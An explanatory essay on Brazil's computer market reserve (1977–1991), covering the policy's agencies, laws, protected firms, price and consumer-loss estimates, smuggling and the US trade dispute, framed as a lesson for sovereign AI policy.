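# Brazil's computer market reserve (1977–1991) and what it suggests for sovereign AI policy

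## What was Brazil's market reserve and how did it work?

The market reserve (*reserva de mercado*) was a Brazilian industrial policy that allowed only Brazilian-owned firms to supply certain classes of computer in Brazil. It began with minicomputers, the mid-sized office machines of the 1970s, and later extended to microcomputers, which include personal computers. Federal officials set the rule in 1976, chose the first protected manufacturers in 1977 and enforced the policy largely by controlling imports. In 1984, Congress put the policy into law for eight years. The government began to open the market in 1990, and the last legal powers behind the reserve expired in October 1992.

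Brazil's market reserve is relevant to AI policy because many governments now pursue "sovereign AI", meaning policies to put AI models, data or compute (the chips and data centres that run the models) under national control. Brazil attempted something similar with computers. It had a large home market, trained engineers and a government willing to turn IBM away. The attempt is over, so its results can be studied.

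### Why Brazil wanted its own computers

In the early 1970s Brazil, then under military rule, relied on computers from IBM, Burroughs and a few other foreign companies. Three groups disliked this, each for its own reasons.

Brazil's economic ministries were short of dollars. Oil prices jumped in 1973, and in 1974 the country ran a trade deficit of $4.69 billion. Imports of data-processing equipment had grown by about 600 per cent in five years, but at $88 million they equalled less than 2 per cent of the deficit. The deficit led the government to restrict imports of capital goods at the end of 1975, so someone had to decide which computers could still be imported.

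The Navy's worry dated from the late 1960s, when it bought British frigates that carried computers made by the British firm Ferranti. Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, describes the fear that in a war Brazil would have neither foreign specialists nor a domestic manufacturer to turn to. In 1971 the Navy and the national development bank, BNDE, set up a joint group to commission a Brazilian minicomputer. A team at the University of São Paulo won the contract with a working prototype, the *Patinho Feio* ("ugly duckling"), which had four kilobytes of memory. Somebody accidentally unplugged it during the official demonstration in July 1972, and Langer suggests that the engineers' quick repair may have helped their case. The team then built the G-10, which gave Brazilian engineers experience that later contributed to the computers of Cobra, a state-backed manufacturer. The government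 founded Cobra in 1974, with Ferranti as its source of technology.

Brazilian engineers wanted work that used their training. Graduates who joined IBM or Burroughs in Brazil rarely found it, because the foreign subsidiaries received finished designs from headquarters and had no design departments. In *Reserva de mercado*, Marques (2000) sets out the reasoning that spread among these engineers, military officers and managers of state companies in the mid-1970s. They reasoned that a university could design a prototype but could not manufacture, sell and service a product, and that the state could not pay for research indefinitely without a return. Foreign companies had no interest in designing minicomputers in Brazil, and Brazilian investors did not want to make them because they expected to lose to the foreign companies in an open market. The investors therefore needed better odds, which a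 reserved market would give them. Marques is a historian of the policy who also worked for its first agency and later ran Cobra, so his is a defender's account, but it is the clearest statement of the reasoning.

### The infant-industry argument

Economists call this logic infant-industry protection, in which a government shields a new domestic industry from imports until it can compete. The premise is that firms lower their costs and improve their products with practice. A newcomer with high costs today might match the leaders in ten years, but not if they undersell it and drive it out of business before then.

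The argument comes with a test that economists associate with John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. To pass, an industry must eventually survive without protection, and its later gains must also repay the early cost to the country with interest. Suppose, with invented figures, that protection costs buyers 100 a year for eight years and the interest rate is 8 per cent. The industry must then return about 85 a year to the country, from the ninth year onward and forever, to break even.

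If the later profits are large enough to cover the early losses, a patient investor could finance those losses without government help. The case for protection therefore also requires either a benefit that the investor can't collect, such as the skills engineers take with them to other firms, or a capital market too thin to lend for so long. Brazil's planners could plausibly argue that both conditions held.

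Trade law did not obviously prohibit the market reserve. In *Legislação de Informática no Brasil*, a chronicle of the legislation, Figueiredo (1986) notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allowed measures favouring infant industries, and that Japan had followed similar policies after the Second World War.

A tariff is the usual tool for this purpose, and critics of the reserve asked why Brazil did not use one. In a 1984 debate that Figueiredo summarises, defenders replied that tariffs would only lead the multinationals to open factories in Brazil, as had happened with cars. The policy's most unusual feature was that it favoured Brazilian owners, whereas a tariff favours any company that builds in Brazil. A foreign company therefore could not get round the reserve by opening a factory there.

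### From import licences to a reserved market

The market reserve began under CAPRE, the commission that coordinated data processing. The government created the commission in April 1972 for a more modest task, to make better use of the computers in federal offices. It sat within the planning secretariat and never had more than about 80 staff. Federal bodies had to consult it before they bought or rented equipment, and its technicians learned to spot machines that were larger than the work required.

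The import restrictions of December 1975 gave this advisory office power over private buyers too. Anyone who wanted to import a computer now had to ask CAPRE for a priority rating. Without one, the importer had to deposit the machine's full value with the foreign-trade authorities for 360 days. CAPRE could approve $100 million of priority imports for 1977. It considered dividing the total among suppliers by quota but chose to judge each request on its merits, which was slower and gave its technicians far more say.

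Early in 1976, IBM moved to launch the System/32, a small business computer, in Brazil, and offered to manufacture it there and export it. The launch would have let IBM take the one part of the market where Brazilian firms thought they had a chance. CAPRE responded in July 1976 with a resolution that reserved minicomputers and their peripherals for national industry.

In 1977 CAPRE held an international competition for the right to make and sell minicomputers in Brazil, with the market reserved for the winners. According to Marques, CAPRE gave heavy weight to applicants' investment plans and their commitment to research and development in Brazil. IBM's machine remained excluded from the market. Three new Brazilian companies won and joined Cobra in the market, and CAPRE admitted a fifth firm, Sisco, soon afterwards.

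| Manufacturer | First source of technology |
|---|---|
| Cobra (state-backed) | Ferranti, Britain |
| SID | Logabax, France |
| Edisa | Fujitsu, Japan |
| Labo | Nixdorf, West Germany |
| Sisco | No licence; a clone of the American Data General Eclipse |

Four of the five firms in the table started from a foreign design under licence, so the reserve was not a ban on foreign technology. In return, CAPRE asked them to hire engineers in Brazil to update the licensed models and then design successors. Marques reports that they had done so by the early 1980s. Sisco, the fifth firm, had worked out the design of the American machine for itself, and it got in by claiming that this put it closer to independence than the licensees.

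In October 1979 a new president, João Figueiredo, abolished CAPRE and gave its work to SEI, the Special Secretariat for Informatics ("informatics" was the Brazilian policy term for computers, peripherals, software and related electronics). SEI answered to the National Security Council, was run by officers from the intelligence service, and had more power than CAPRE. In 1980 it set new criteria for import requests, required federal bodies to get its consent before buying or renting computers, and gave Brazilian products preference in public tenders. In 1981 it added conditions for anyone proposing to make minicomputers or microcomputers.

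CAPRE's size classes of the 1970s did not include microcomputers. Marques estimates that the segments CAPRE reserved in 1976 made up little more than a tenth of the Brazilian computer market, and their buyers were specialists in large organisations. When the microcomputer arrived, the existing protection for minicomputers covered it too, "completely by accident" in Langer's phrase. A rule for a narrow class of office equipment now applied to a machine that shops, schools and households wanted, so its prices, and the smuggling they encouraged, became a public matter in the 1980s.

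According to Tigre (1982), in *O Brasil e a Indústria Mundial de Informática*, the market under SEI was divided between national firms, which had microcomputers, minicomputers and peripherals, and foreign firms, which kept the large systems. IBM and Burroughs could therefore continue to supply mainframes to Brazilian banks and ministries, but the customer still needed consent for anything imported.

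### One application, step by step

In 1978, a Brazilian-owned wholesaler in São Paulo might have wanted a Hewlett-Packard minicomputer to print its invoices. CAPRE's dealings with real applicants show how its officials would have treated the request.

The wholesaler files an import request with a master plan that describes the machine's work, the staff who will run it, the costs and the system's expected life. A technician first checks whether the company needs a computer of this size. Plans to use the machine for only one shift a day count against the applicant, and a firm with no trained staff may be told to rent time at a service bureau and apply again later.

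If the plan is sound, the technician then looks for a "national similar", a Brazilian product that could do the same job. Cobra sells a minicomputer that can print invoices, so CAPRE refuses. The Dutch wholesaler Makro had a similar experience in 1976, when it asked for six Hewlett-Packard machines worth nearly $1.2 million, including new terminals. CAPRE withheld its decision until Makro signed with Cobra instead, becoming Cobra's first private customer.

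Being Brazilian would not help the wholesaler, since the ownership rule applied to suppliers, and CAPRE also turned down Garoto, a Brazilian chocolate maker and exporter. Nor could the wholesaler count on approval by offering to import a computer without using the country's dollars. When Labortex, the subsidiary of a German rubber company, proposed to bring in an American NCR minicomputer without any transfer of foreign exchange, CAPRE still refused, saying that it would then have to approve every other request with an equally weak technical case. By then, the shortage of dollars that had given CAPRE its power over imports no longer determined its decisions.

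If Hewlett-Packard had offered to build the machine in Brazil, officials would have refused because the company was foreign-owned. If a Brazilian firm had proposed to build it under licence, it would have met the ownership requirement, and officials would then have considered where the design came from. They could accept a foreign design as a starting point if the firm had a credible plan to develop its own. After 1981, the licence contract would also have gone through a procedure that SEI shared with the patent office. By the end of 1979, CAPRE had approved only 54 of the 142 manufacturing projects it had examined.

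The system left much to the judgement of individual officials. In one case, a technician found an Italian drug company's request well prepared, but his superior vetoed it because it lacked a study of what size of machine the company needed. Users complained that decisions were arbitrary, and this was harder to rebut because the system had no basis in statute.

### The 1984 law

The government sent a bill to Congress in 1984 and asked for a decision within 45 days. Congress chose the reserve over a rival bill from Senator Roberto Campos, the reserve's harshest critic, which would have let Brazilian firms form partnerships freely with foreign ones and used tariffs and incentives to favour national producers. Figueiredo reports that the new law restricted the protected segments to firms with wholly Brazilian capital and control, and banned joint ventures with foreign companies to make computers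 or peripherals.

The stated aim of the Informatics Law, Law 7.232 of 29 October 1984, was national capability in informatics, which it defined broadly enough to include semiconductors, digital machines, software, databases and technical services (text in Ministério da Ciência e Tecnologia, *Tecnologia da Informação*, 2005). Article 4 lists the law's tools, including tax and financial incentives for national firms and, in item 8, control of informatics imports for eight years from publication. The law also created a council, CONIN, under the president of the republic, with ministers and eight members from outside government. Every three years, CONIN was to propose a national plan for Congress to approve. Congress passed the first plan in April 1986, and a note in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 7.463, de 17 de abril de 1986* (1986) records its extension to November 1990.

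The law only partly meets the infant-industry test. Its principles include lower costs and greater international competitiveness, which suggests that the industry was expected to mature, and its import clause sets a date on which protection ends. But Article 4 does not make that protection conditional on meeting price or performance targets along the way, so a firm that failed to improve would stay protected for as long as one that did.

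### When the reserve began and ended

Histories of the reserve give different dates for it, mostly because they count from different events. A 1976 resolution created the rule, and a 1977 competition determined which firms it would protect. Marques counts from the competition and dates the policy from 1977 to 1990.

Fernando Collor's government abandoned the policy in practice in 1990. By November, a department of the science and technology secretariat had replaced SEI, according to the list of legal acts in the Ministério da Ciência e Tecnologia's *Tecnologia da Informação* (2010). On 23 October 1991, Congress passed a new informatics law, Law 8.248, which immediately repealed much of the 1984 law and offered tax benefits to firms that manufactured in Brazil and spent on research there. But officials kept the legal power to rule on manufacturing projects and approve imports until 29 October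 1992, when the import controls reached the end of their original eight-year term.

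## What did the protected industry achieve, and what did it cost?

By the mid-1980s Brazilian-owned firms held about half of the country's computer market. Brazilian engineers had designed a successful minicomputer, and by 1988 they had an operating system to rival an American standard. But the personal computers Brazilian firms sold were typically three to five years behind the international market in value for money, and the best available estimate is that protection cost buyers almost a fifth of what they spent on them.

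### Market share, output and jobs

In 1979 Brazilian firms took 23 per cent of computer revenue in Brazil. By 1986 their share was near 50 per cent, according to Tigre's *Perspectivas da indústria brasileira de computadores na 2ª metade da década* (1986). Domestic firms held a larger share of their home market only in the United States and Japan. The Brazilian firms' revenue had grown about sixteenfold in real terms in six years.

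The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Tigre, who wanted the reserve kept indefinitely, thought European computer firms were technically stronger than Brazilian ones but struggled at home because they competed directly with the world leaders. Brazilian firms faced no such competition in the reserved segments. Their market share was also measured by money spent, so high prices raised it. *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990* (Beck, 2012) similarly attributes Brazil's place as the world's eighth-largest computer market in 1986 partly to inflated prices for microcomputers and peripherals.

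Measuring output by the number of machines avoids the price problem. The figures below come from *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993), which compiled them from official reports. They cover legal production only. The 16-bit machines were clones of the IBM PC, and the 8-bit machines they displaced copied older designs such as the Apple II.

| Year | Microcomputers produced | 16-bit share of units |
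|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 614 | |
| 1981 | 1,516 | |
| 1982 | 22,459 | |
| 1983 | 55,711 | |
| 1984 | 89,272 | |
| 1985 | 157,338 | 6% |
| 1986 | 183,056 | 21% |
| 1987 | 138,874 | 34% |
| 1988 | 70,534 | 69% |
| 1989 | 92,461 | 82% |
| 1990 | 99,020 | 73% |

The drop between 1987 and 1988 partly reflects a change in the sample of firms. *The US and Brazil*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported supporters' boast that the policy had produced some 300 manufacturers and 600,000 microcomputers. The microcomputer figure is credible, since cumulative output in the table passes 600,000 during 1987.

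Jobs are harder to credit to the policy. Ribeiro, Prochnik and DeNegri (2010), in *Crescimento e Produtividade da Indústria de Informática Brasileira*, cite a figure of about 100,000 informatics workers in 1990. At least two-thirds of them worked in data processing, and a bank would have needed people to enter its data no matter who made its computers. Only about 5,000 worked in manufacturing computers and peripherals.

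The engineers who had argued for the reserve wanted design work more than factory jobs, and some of them got it. Silva, Bastos and Borges (2026) recall in *Autonomia e Soberania Digital* that students went straight from university into jobs at computer firms. All three writers are insiders who took part in several of the projects they describe, but the products of those years support their account.

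### Cobra's minicomputer, Plurix and SOX

Cobra began by assembling foreign designs. In 1980 it launched the Cobra 530, a minicomputer that its engineers developed from earlier research at the University of São Paulo. They also wrote its operating system. Silva and colleagues report that Cobra placed five or six thousand systems of this line. Tigre says Cobra developed it more out of political will than for market reasons, but he calls it a commercial success.

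Two later projects developed alternatives to UNIX, an operating system from the American company AT&T that was becoming the standard for machines with many users. Researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro had used UNIX during their doctorates abroad but could not get a licence for it in Brazil. In 1982 they started writing their own version, Plurix, and had a working prototype in 1984. They designed it alongside a computer with several processors, and Plurix could share work among them on equal terms, which was still uncommon. A few Brazilian companies licensed Plurix, and the university later used a descendant of it for teaching.

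Cobra's system, SOX, took some 80 people and an estimated $20 million to develop. The team started from AT&T's published description of how UNIX should behave and wrote about 49,000 lines of code to reproduce that behaviour without using AT&T's code. In 1989 SOX passed 4,000 tests without a failure (Cardoso, *Uma batalha de Unix-compatíveis brasileiros*), and X/Open, a European body that set standards for such systems, certified it. According to Silva and colleagues, no other system developed outside the United States had achieved this at the time.

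Itautec, Scopus and Labo licensed the SOX technology, but other protected firms fought it. Edisa and SID already sold their own UNIX-like systems and wanted a legal licence from AT&T. In 1988 SEI refused SID's request after Cobra argued that SOX was similar. The refusal extended the old "national similar" test to software. The next year five manufacturers published a manifesto that dismissed SOX as an "academic achievement". By then the government had agreed to let UNIX in. Cardoso reports that Cobra came under new management in 1990 and dropped SOX for an American company's UNIX.

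SOX's certification is good evidence that Brazilian engineers could meet a demanding international specification. SOX competed with licensed UNIX too briefly for anyone to judge whether it could have made money.

### The clone makers

By contrast, every personal computer that Brazilian firms made was a clone of a well-known foreign design, usually an American one. Eiras (2025) catalogues them by family in *A Reserva de Mercado e o Nascimento da Indústria de Microinformática*. Prologica copied Tandy's TRS-80, Microdigital copied Sinclair's cheap British machines, Unitron copied the Apple II and later the Macintosh, and Scopus and Itautec made IBM-compatible PCs. By 1986, Brazil had 37 microcomputer manufacturers, more than Tigre thought the market could support.

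Starting a firm could be cheap. Forbes described an engineering teacher named Elias who started one in the basement of a supermarket in an industrial suburb of São Paulo after the government banned imports of small computers in 1982. He worked from IBM's technical manuals, had a product on the market by 1983 and at first made 20 machines a month.

How much engineering skill this built is disputed. Tigre distinguished plain copying, often with smuggled parts, from "creative emulation", in which engineers corrected faults in the original and redesigned it around Brazilian components that did not match the foreign specification. He also argued that a small firm had little choice but to follow IBM's design, because most independent software companies by then wrote for it. Outsiders could find it hard to tell copying from creative emulation. Scopus long maintained that Sisne, its substitute for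 Microsoft's MS-DOS, was original work, but Beck reports that it later admitted copying parts of Microsoft's code.

Seward's account of the reserve's decline is harsher. He writes that PC clones required little or no technological development, and that companies doing serious research were often at a disadvantage against rivals willing to smuggle components or copy foreign technology. Each man may be right about different firms. The reserve kept foreign competitors out, but a Brazilian company that paid for research still had to compete on price with Brazilian companies that didn't.

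### How far behind were Brazilian PCs?

Because the industry made clones, its products are unusually easy to compare with foreign ones. Tigre found that Apple II clones cost 250 per cent more than the American price in 1982 but only 8 per cent more in 1984, although printers, disk drives and other peripherals still cost two to four times as much as in the United States. The IBM-compatible machines that followed were expensive again. Beck reproduces a consultancy's figures for 1987, in which a basic PC-XT with a printer averaged $5,850 in Brazil and $1,850 in the United States.

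Results like these depend heavily on the choice of machine. The economists Luzio and Greenstein tried to cover the whole market by building a quarterly series from price lists in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*. The series runs from October 1984 to July 1992 and has 2,461 observations on 513 models from Brazilian manufacturers.

Their tool was a hedonic price index, which corrects for changes in quality by estimating what each product feature adds to the price. Without the correction, a 1990 PC that cost the same as a 1984 PC would look like no progress, though it was a far better machine. They estimated an equation of this form:

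log of price = constant + effect of the quarter + effect of the model's age + sum of (value of each feature × amount of that feature)

The features included memory, disk capacity, processor type and whether the price covered a monitor. The estimates imply that doubling a machine's memory raised its price by about 28 per cent, other things equal. If a manufacturer doubled the memory and kept the price the same, the index would fall by about 22 per cent. The quarter effects measure the price changes that features and age do not explain, and so show how the quality-adjusted price moved over time.

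To compare Brazilian and American prices, Luzio and Greenstein priced the average Brazilian machine of 1984 with two equations: their own for Brazil, and one that the economists Ernst Berndt and Zvi Griliches had estimated for American PCs. The American price was 53.4 per cent of the Brazilian one. For later years, they adjusted each price using that country's price index.

Brazilian PCs improved quickly. Their quality-adjusted price in dollars fell by 4.6 per cent a quarter up to early 1990. They did not catch up, because the leaders were improving too. In 1985 Brazilian buyers got the value for money that had been available in the United States in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years. In the published version, which has the same title, Luzio and Greenstein (1995) give a typical lag of three to five years.

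Beck cites a shorter gap of one to two years for standard microcomputers, but this is the delay before a technology first went on sale in Brazil. A new type of PC could arrive a year late and still cost so much that its buyer got no more for the money than an American buyer had several years earlier.

Prices fell faster once Collor's government began to open the market in 1990. In dollars, the quarterly fall went from 4.6 to 15.0 per cent, but much of that acceleration came from the exchange rate. In Brazilian currency adjusted for inflation, it went only from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. The lag shrank to about four years. Luzio and Greenstein describe firms that cut prices sharply and shut down inefficient product lines as soon as foreign competition became likely.

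### The loss to buyers

Luzio and Greenstein used the same data to estimate how much protection reduced consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers were willing to pay for a good and what they did pay. Their published article put the loss at close to 20 per cent of Brazilian spending on microcomputers. Their 1993 working paper had put it at 33 per cent, or $716 million in total from 1984 to 1988. The published figure is the one to cite, but the working paper shows the calculation year by year.

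For 1984 it needs three numbers. Legal sales were $126.54 million. The American price was 0.534 of the Brazilian one, so access to American prices would have cut the price by a fraction k = 1 − 0.534 = 0.466. The elasticity of demand, e, was 1.5, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 1.5 per cent. The loss is then

k × sales × (1 + k × e / 2) = 0.466 × 126.54 × (1 + 0.466 × 0.75) ≈ $79.6 million.

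Buyers would have saved about $59 million of this on the machines they bought. The other $21 million is the benefit they lost by buying fewer machines at the Brazilian price. The formula also reproduces the working paper's results for the other years.

| Year | Legal sales ($m) | US price ÷ Brazilian price | Extra cost in Brazil | Loss to buyers ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 126.5 | 0.534 | 87% | 79.6 |
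| 1985 | 383.9 | 0.633 | 58% | 179.4 |
| 1986 | 745.6 | 0.697 | 43% | 276.9 |
| 1987 | 644.0 | 0.844 | 18% | 112.1 |
| 1988 | 279.2 | 0.789 | 27% | 68.3 |

These figures are not entirely consistent. Luzio and Greenstein write in the text of their working paper that a similar computer cost 70 to 100 per cent more in Brazil, but only the 1984 figure falls in that range. The lag is also hard to reconcile with the price difference. If American prices were falling at least as fast as Brazilian ones, an extra cost of 27 per cent in 1988 corresponds to a lag of little more than a year.

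The 18 per cent figure for 1987 is also far from the consultancy's figures, in which a PC-XT bundle cost three times the American price. The printer in that bundle may explain some of the difference, since peripherals were especially expensive in Brazil. With the PC-XT prices, the same formula gives a loss of about $670 million for 1987 instead of $112 million.

The price gap is hard to measure partly because Brazilian prices are converted into dollars at the official exchange rate, which the government froze for parts of 1986 and 1989. This overstates Brazilian prices when the currency is overvalued and understates them when it is undervalued. In the working paper's dollar index, quality-adjusted prices more than quadruple between the third and fourth quarters of 1988, but in Brazilian currency they rise by 6 per cent. The finding that Brazilian PCs were worse value throughout is solid,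 but estimates of the gap in any one year are unreliable.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimated loss is too small because it leaves out the productivity lost by businesses whose computers were expensive or out of date, such as exporters that depended on computer-controlled machine tools. It also ignores the narrower choice of models. The elasticity comes from American data on all computing equipment, and Luzio and Greenstein expect that demand for PCs alone was more sensitive to price, which would raise the estimate.

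The loss to buyers was larger than the loss to Brazil, because part of what buyers overpaid went to Brazilian manufacturers as profit. Luzio and Greenstein had no data on the manufacturers' costs, so they could not say how much, though they used half of the buyers' loss as an illustration.

The estimate also leaves out the value of what engineers learned, which is the benefit that infant-industry protection is meant to produce. At 8 per cent interest, it would take benefits of about $68 million a year, from 1989 onward and forever, to make up for the losses the working paper estimates for 1984 to 1988. If losses are instead put at the published rate of 20 per cent of spending, the required benefit is about $40 million a year. Either amount is possible for an economy of Brazil's size, but Luzio and Greenstein did not try to measure the benefits.

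### Smuggling

Many buyers avoided the protected price by buying smuggled computers. In the consultancy's figures for 1987, a smuggled PC-XT cost $2,460 on average, a third more than in the United States but less than half the legal Brazilian price.

Whether a buyer could evade the import barrier depended mostly on size. Luzio and Greenstein explain that large companies and public bodies had to buy legally because they were easy targets for raids. Individuals and small businesses could evade the barrier, but they had to rely on illegal repair services if a machine broke down. The legal industry therefore sold almost entirely to big firms and the state, so taxpayers bore part of the cost of protection.

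Smugglers also dealt in parts. According to Tigre, smuggling of Apple-type machines and then of PCs had declined by 1986 as Brazilian prices fell, but large numbers of printers and floppy-disk drives were still entering illegally. A list of seized goods in Beck has 11,913 integrated circuits and only 180 microcomputers. Some protected manufacturers evidently bought from smugglers, since Seward names smuggled components as one way firms undercut their rivals.

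The size of the smuggling trade is uncertain. Beck cites estimates from the business magazine *Exame* that smuggled machines made up 25 per cent of the microcomputers in use in 1987, and that contraband in professional electronics and software was worth some $300 million a year. *Exame* drew on the police, the tax authorities, SEI and an association of computer users, and Beck's own interviews with large corporate users supported the figures.

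A much higher figure, 65 per cent of the PC market by 1991, is poorly supported. Luzio and Greenstein attribute it to "some estimates", cite only a *Chicago Tribune* article of 4 November 1991, and don't explain how anyone arrived at it. Even if it is right, it is weak evidence about the 1980s, because by 1991 the government had already promised to end the reserve and buyers expected weak enforcement. It also can't be combined with the 25 per cent for 1987 to show a trend, because the 1991 figure is a share of the market and the 1987 figure is a share of all machines in use. Even after the market had opened, an IBM manager quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel* could not estimate the number of PCs in Brazil more precisely than 1.5 to 2.5 million, because so many had come in as contraband.

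## Why did the industry not catch up, and why was the reserve dropped?

Brazilian firms could not match foreign prices because they made too few computers and their parts cost too much. Officials also applied rules written for minicomputers to the personal computer, which was a very different business. By the late 1980s the policy had lost many of its supporters in Congress and industry, and Fernando Collor won the presidency on a promise to open the market. American trade pressure loosened the reserve but did not end it.

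### Expensive parts and small production runs

Luzio and Greenstein list three reasons other researchers have given for the industry's failure to catch up. Imported chips and Brazilian-made peripherals, such as hard disks, were expensive. Domestic-content rules forced computer makers to buy transistors, capacitors and picture tubes from a few Brazilian suppliers, at about two to five times world prices. Bureaucracy limited competition and the entry of new suppliers.

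The reserve let a computer maker charge more, but the local-content rules worked against this by raising its costs. In an invented example, a PC costs $1,000 to make at world prices, including $200 for parts covered by the rules. If Brazilian suppliers charge three times the world price for those parts, the PC costs $1,400 to make. The manufacturer's costs are then 40 per cent higher than its foreign rivals', even if its own engineers and assembly workers are just as good.

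The government eventually accepted much of this diagnosis. Until mid-1992 Brazil charged tariffs of 30 to 50 per cent on critical inputs such as chips and 50 per cent on finished goods. According to Beck, the schedule adopted that May eliminated the tariff on critical inputs but lowered the tariff on finished goods only to 40 and then 35 per cent.

The complaint about limited entry fits the parts suppliers better than the PC makers. Brazil's 37 microcomputer manufacturers made an average of about 5,000 machines each in 1986, when IBM was planning a single plant in Mexico to make about 120,000 a year. Beck concludes that Brazil had too many computer firms, and that even the largest was too small to bring its costs down to international levels.

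Some of the extra cost had little to do with the reserve. Even in an open market, Brazilian manufacturers would still have paid high interest rates and held large stocks of parts to guard against unreliable deliveries.

### Rules written for minicomputers

Costly parts cannot fully explain why the industry did not catch up, because Brazilian firms did well in minicomputers, where they soon replaced their licensed designs with their own. Marques divides the policy into an open first phase that worked and an authoritarian second phase that failed.

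In the first phase, professors, military engineers and managers of state companies argued about the policy at conferences and in the trade press. Marques believes their criticism kept CAPRE to its purpose of building local design skills. In 1979 the military regime's intelligence service, the SNI, formed a commission to investigate them. Its officers interrogated professors and tapped telephones, and public discussion soon covered only technical matters. Officers from the commission then took charge of SEI.

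These officers had dismissed CAPRE's policy as timid, but they kept many of its procedures, which CAPRE's staff had given them in manuals. The procedures suited minicomputers, which specialists bought for tens of thousands of dollars after negotiating the terms. A personal computer was closer to a household appliance. Its technology was much more standardised, so cost differences mattered far more, and officials needed to reconsider which parts Brazil should make and which it should import. Marques says SEI extended the reserve to microcomputers without discussing this.

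Marques is persuasive about the mismatch between the rules and the machine, but less so about what an open debate would have changed. The participants in the 1970s debate had professional reasons to want computers designed in Brazil, and they did not include the shops and households that later wanted PCs. Minicomputers were also a shrinking business everywhere. Marques notes that by 2000 Data General had disappeared and Compaq had bought Digital, another American minicomputer maker. He also has a stake in the argument, since he worked for CAPRE during the phase he praises.

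Marques and Beck disagree about how long intelligence officers controlled SEI. Marques says they controlled it until 1990, with one short break. Beck says the last officials with strong links to the intelligence service (SNI) left in 1985 and a more pragmatic secretary took over. If Beck is right, the SNI's influence helps explain the early decisions about microcomputers but not the collapse in 1990.

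### Comparisons with Mexico and Asia

Mexico's milder policy offers a partial test of whether Brazil's was simply too strict. Mexico's 1981 programme let foreign companies own mainframe and minicomputer factories outright but limited them to minority stakes in microcomputers. Apple and Hewlett-Packard accepted Mexican majority partners. IBM refused, and in July 1985 the government let it own a PC plant outright. In return, IBM was to make 603,000 machines in five years and export 92 per cent of them.

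IBM made only 3,400 computers in 1986, and its managers told Beck that the company would export none before 1988. Hewlett-Packard and Apple soon bought out their Mexican partners. The policy had lasted about four years.

Brazil held out for about fourteen years. Beck attributes the difference partly to Brazil's home market, which was three to four times the size of Mexico's, and partly to the policy's stronger backers, including the armed forces and Brazil's two largest private banks, which had invested in computer firms. Brazil also got more from the multinationals. The large foreign companies that had refused to license their minicomputer designs in 1977 agreed to license more powerful ones in 1984.

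Mexican manufacturers nevertheless had much the same problems as Brazilian ones. According to Beck, they sold outdated technology at 50 to 75 per cent above international prices, so admitting foreign companies as junior partners was not enough to make an industry competitive. Once Mexico opened fully, its PC exports rose from $553 million in 1990 to $3.8 billion in 1997, but foreign companies dominated the industry. Unlike Brazil, Mexico also had a border and a free-trade agreement with the United States.

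Marques counts Japan and South Korea as successes among the Asian countries that promoted their own computer makers, while India's attempt failed in the medium term, as Brazil's did. Protection alone therefore does not explain why some countries succeeded and others failed.

Weak exports may explain why Brazil's industry did not catch up. South Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers sold heavily abroad, which gave them longer production runs and forced them to satisfy buyers who had a choice. Taiwan's Acer had 11 per cent of Mexico's PC market by 1998. Brazil's informatics exports grew by only 18 per cent between 1981 and 1989, and firms could stay protected without exporting because the 1984 law set no export targets.

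So the cause was more likely protection without exports or deadlines than protection itself. But South Korea also had conglomerates that made their own chips, and Taiwan had years of experience making electronics for foreign companies, so comparing these countries can't isolate a single cause.

### How the policy lost its backers

Brazilian PCs had been bad value for years before the reserve ended, so poor results alone did not end it. Seward attributes the collapse both to the industry's technical weakness and to the way Brazil returned to democracy and opened its economy. He writes that by mid-1986 even the trade press that had championed the reserve was asking whether it helped Brazilian owners more than Brazilian technology. Colonel Edison Dytz, who had run SEI until 1985, was a harsh critic by 1987.

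Democracy weakened the policy, as Beck explains. Under the generals, the National Security Council had shielded SEI from political pressure. After civilians took over in 1985, authority passed to CONIN, the council created by the 1984 law. CONIN was soon nearly paralyzed because the communications minister opposed the reserve and the science minister defended it. Several of the law's strongest supporters lost or gave up their seats in Congress around the November 1986 elections.

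Computer users gained a say in the policy at the same time. FIESP, the federation of São Paulo's industries, had a seat on CONIN and represented many companies that needed modern computers to compete. It said it supported the policy but complained about slow import licensing. The car industry had already forced SEI to drop a plan to extend the reserve to car electronics.

The 1984 law also gave foreign companies a fixed text to search for loopholes. Hewlett-Packard found one with Iochpe, a Brazilian banking group. Iochpe satisfied the ownership rule by owning all the shares of their new minicomputer company, Tesis. Hewlett-Packard bought debentures, a form of debt, worth half Tesis's initial capital, and could convert them into shares if the law ever allowed it. SEI helped work out the arrangement, and Hewlett-Packard's representatives thought SEI would have rejected it before 1986.

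Computer sales slowed in 1987 after a decade of rapid growth. The Cruzado Plan, the government's attempt to stop inflation, had failed. Many small manufacturers closed. Most of the larger ones had heavy losses and began to look abroad for partners with money and technology. Firms with foreign partners had less reason to defend restrictions on foreign companies, so the reserve was losing support among the companies it protected.

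### The dispute with the United States

On 7 September 1985, Brazil's independence day, President Ronald Reagan announced an investigation of the reserve under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows a president to retaliate against unfair trade practices. Brazil circulated its objections in GATT's *United States Investigation of Brazilian Informatics Law and Practices* (1985). Beck argues that Reagan mainly wanted to show a protectionist Congress that he was tough on trade. IBM and other American companies established in Brazil wanted to avoid a dispute, and no American firm answered the US government's request for written submissions.

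The two governments came close to a settlement. Reagan found Brazil's policies "unreasonable" in October 1986, but in December he suspended the parts of the case on the market reserve and its administration because Brazil had promised to apply its rules more flexibly. In June 1987 he also suspended the intellectual-property part (Reagan Library, *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, 1987).

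Then SEI refused to let Microsoft license MS-DOS in Brazil, arguing that Scopus's substitute, Sisne, was functionally equivalent. On 13 November 1987, Reagan announced that he intended to raise tariffs on Brazilian exports and ban imports of Brazilian computer products. He said the tariffs would offset an estimated $105 million in lost American sales (Reagan Library, 1987).

The threat did damage before any tariff took effect. The list of possible targets covered goods worth more than $700 million in 1986, according to SUNS (1987), a trade negotiations bulletin, and exporters could not tell which goods Washington would choose. The Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil* reported that some American buyers had already suspended orders. The ban on computers mattered much less, because the only computers Brazil sold to the United States were made by American multinationals.

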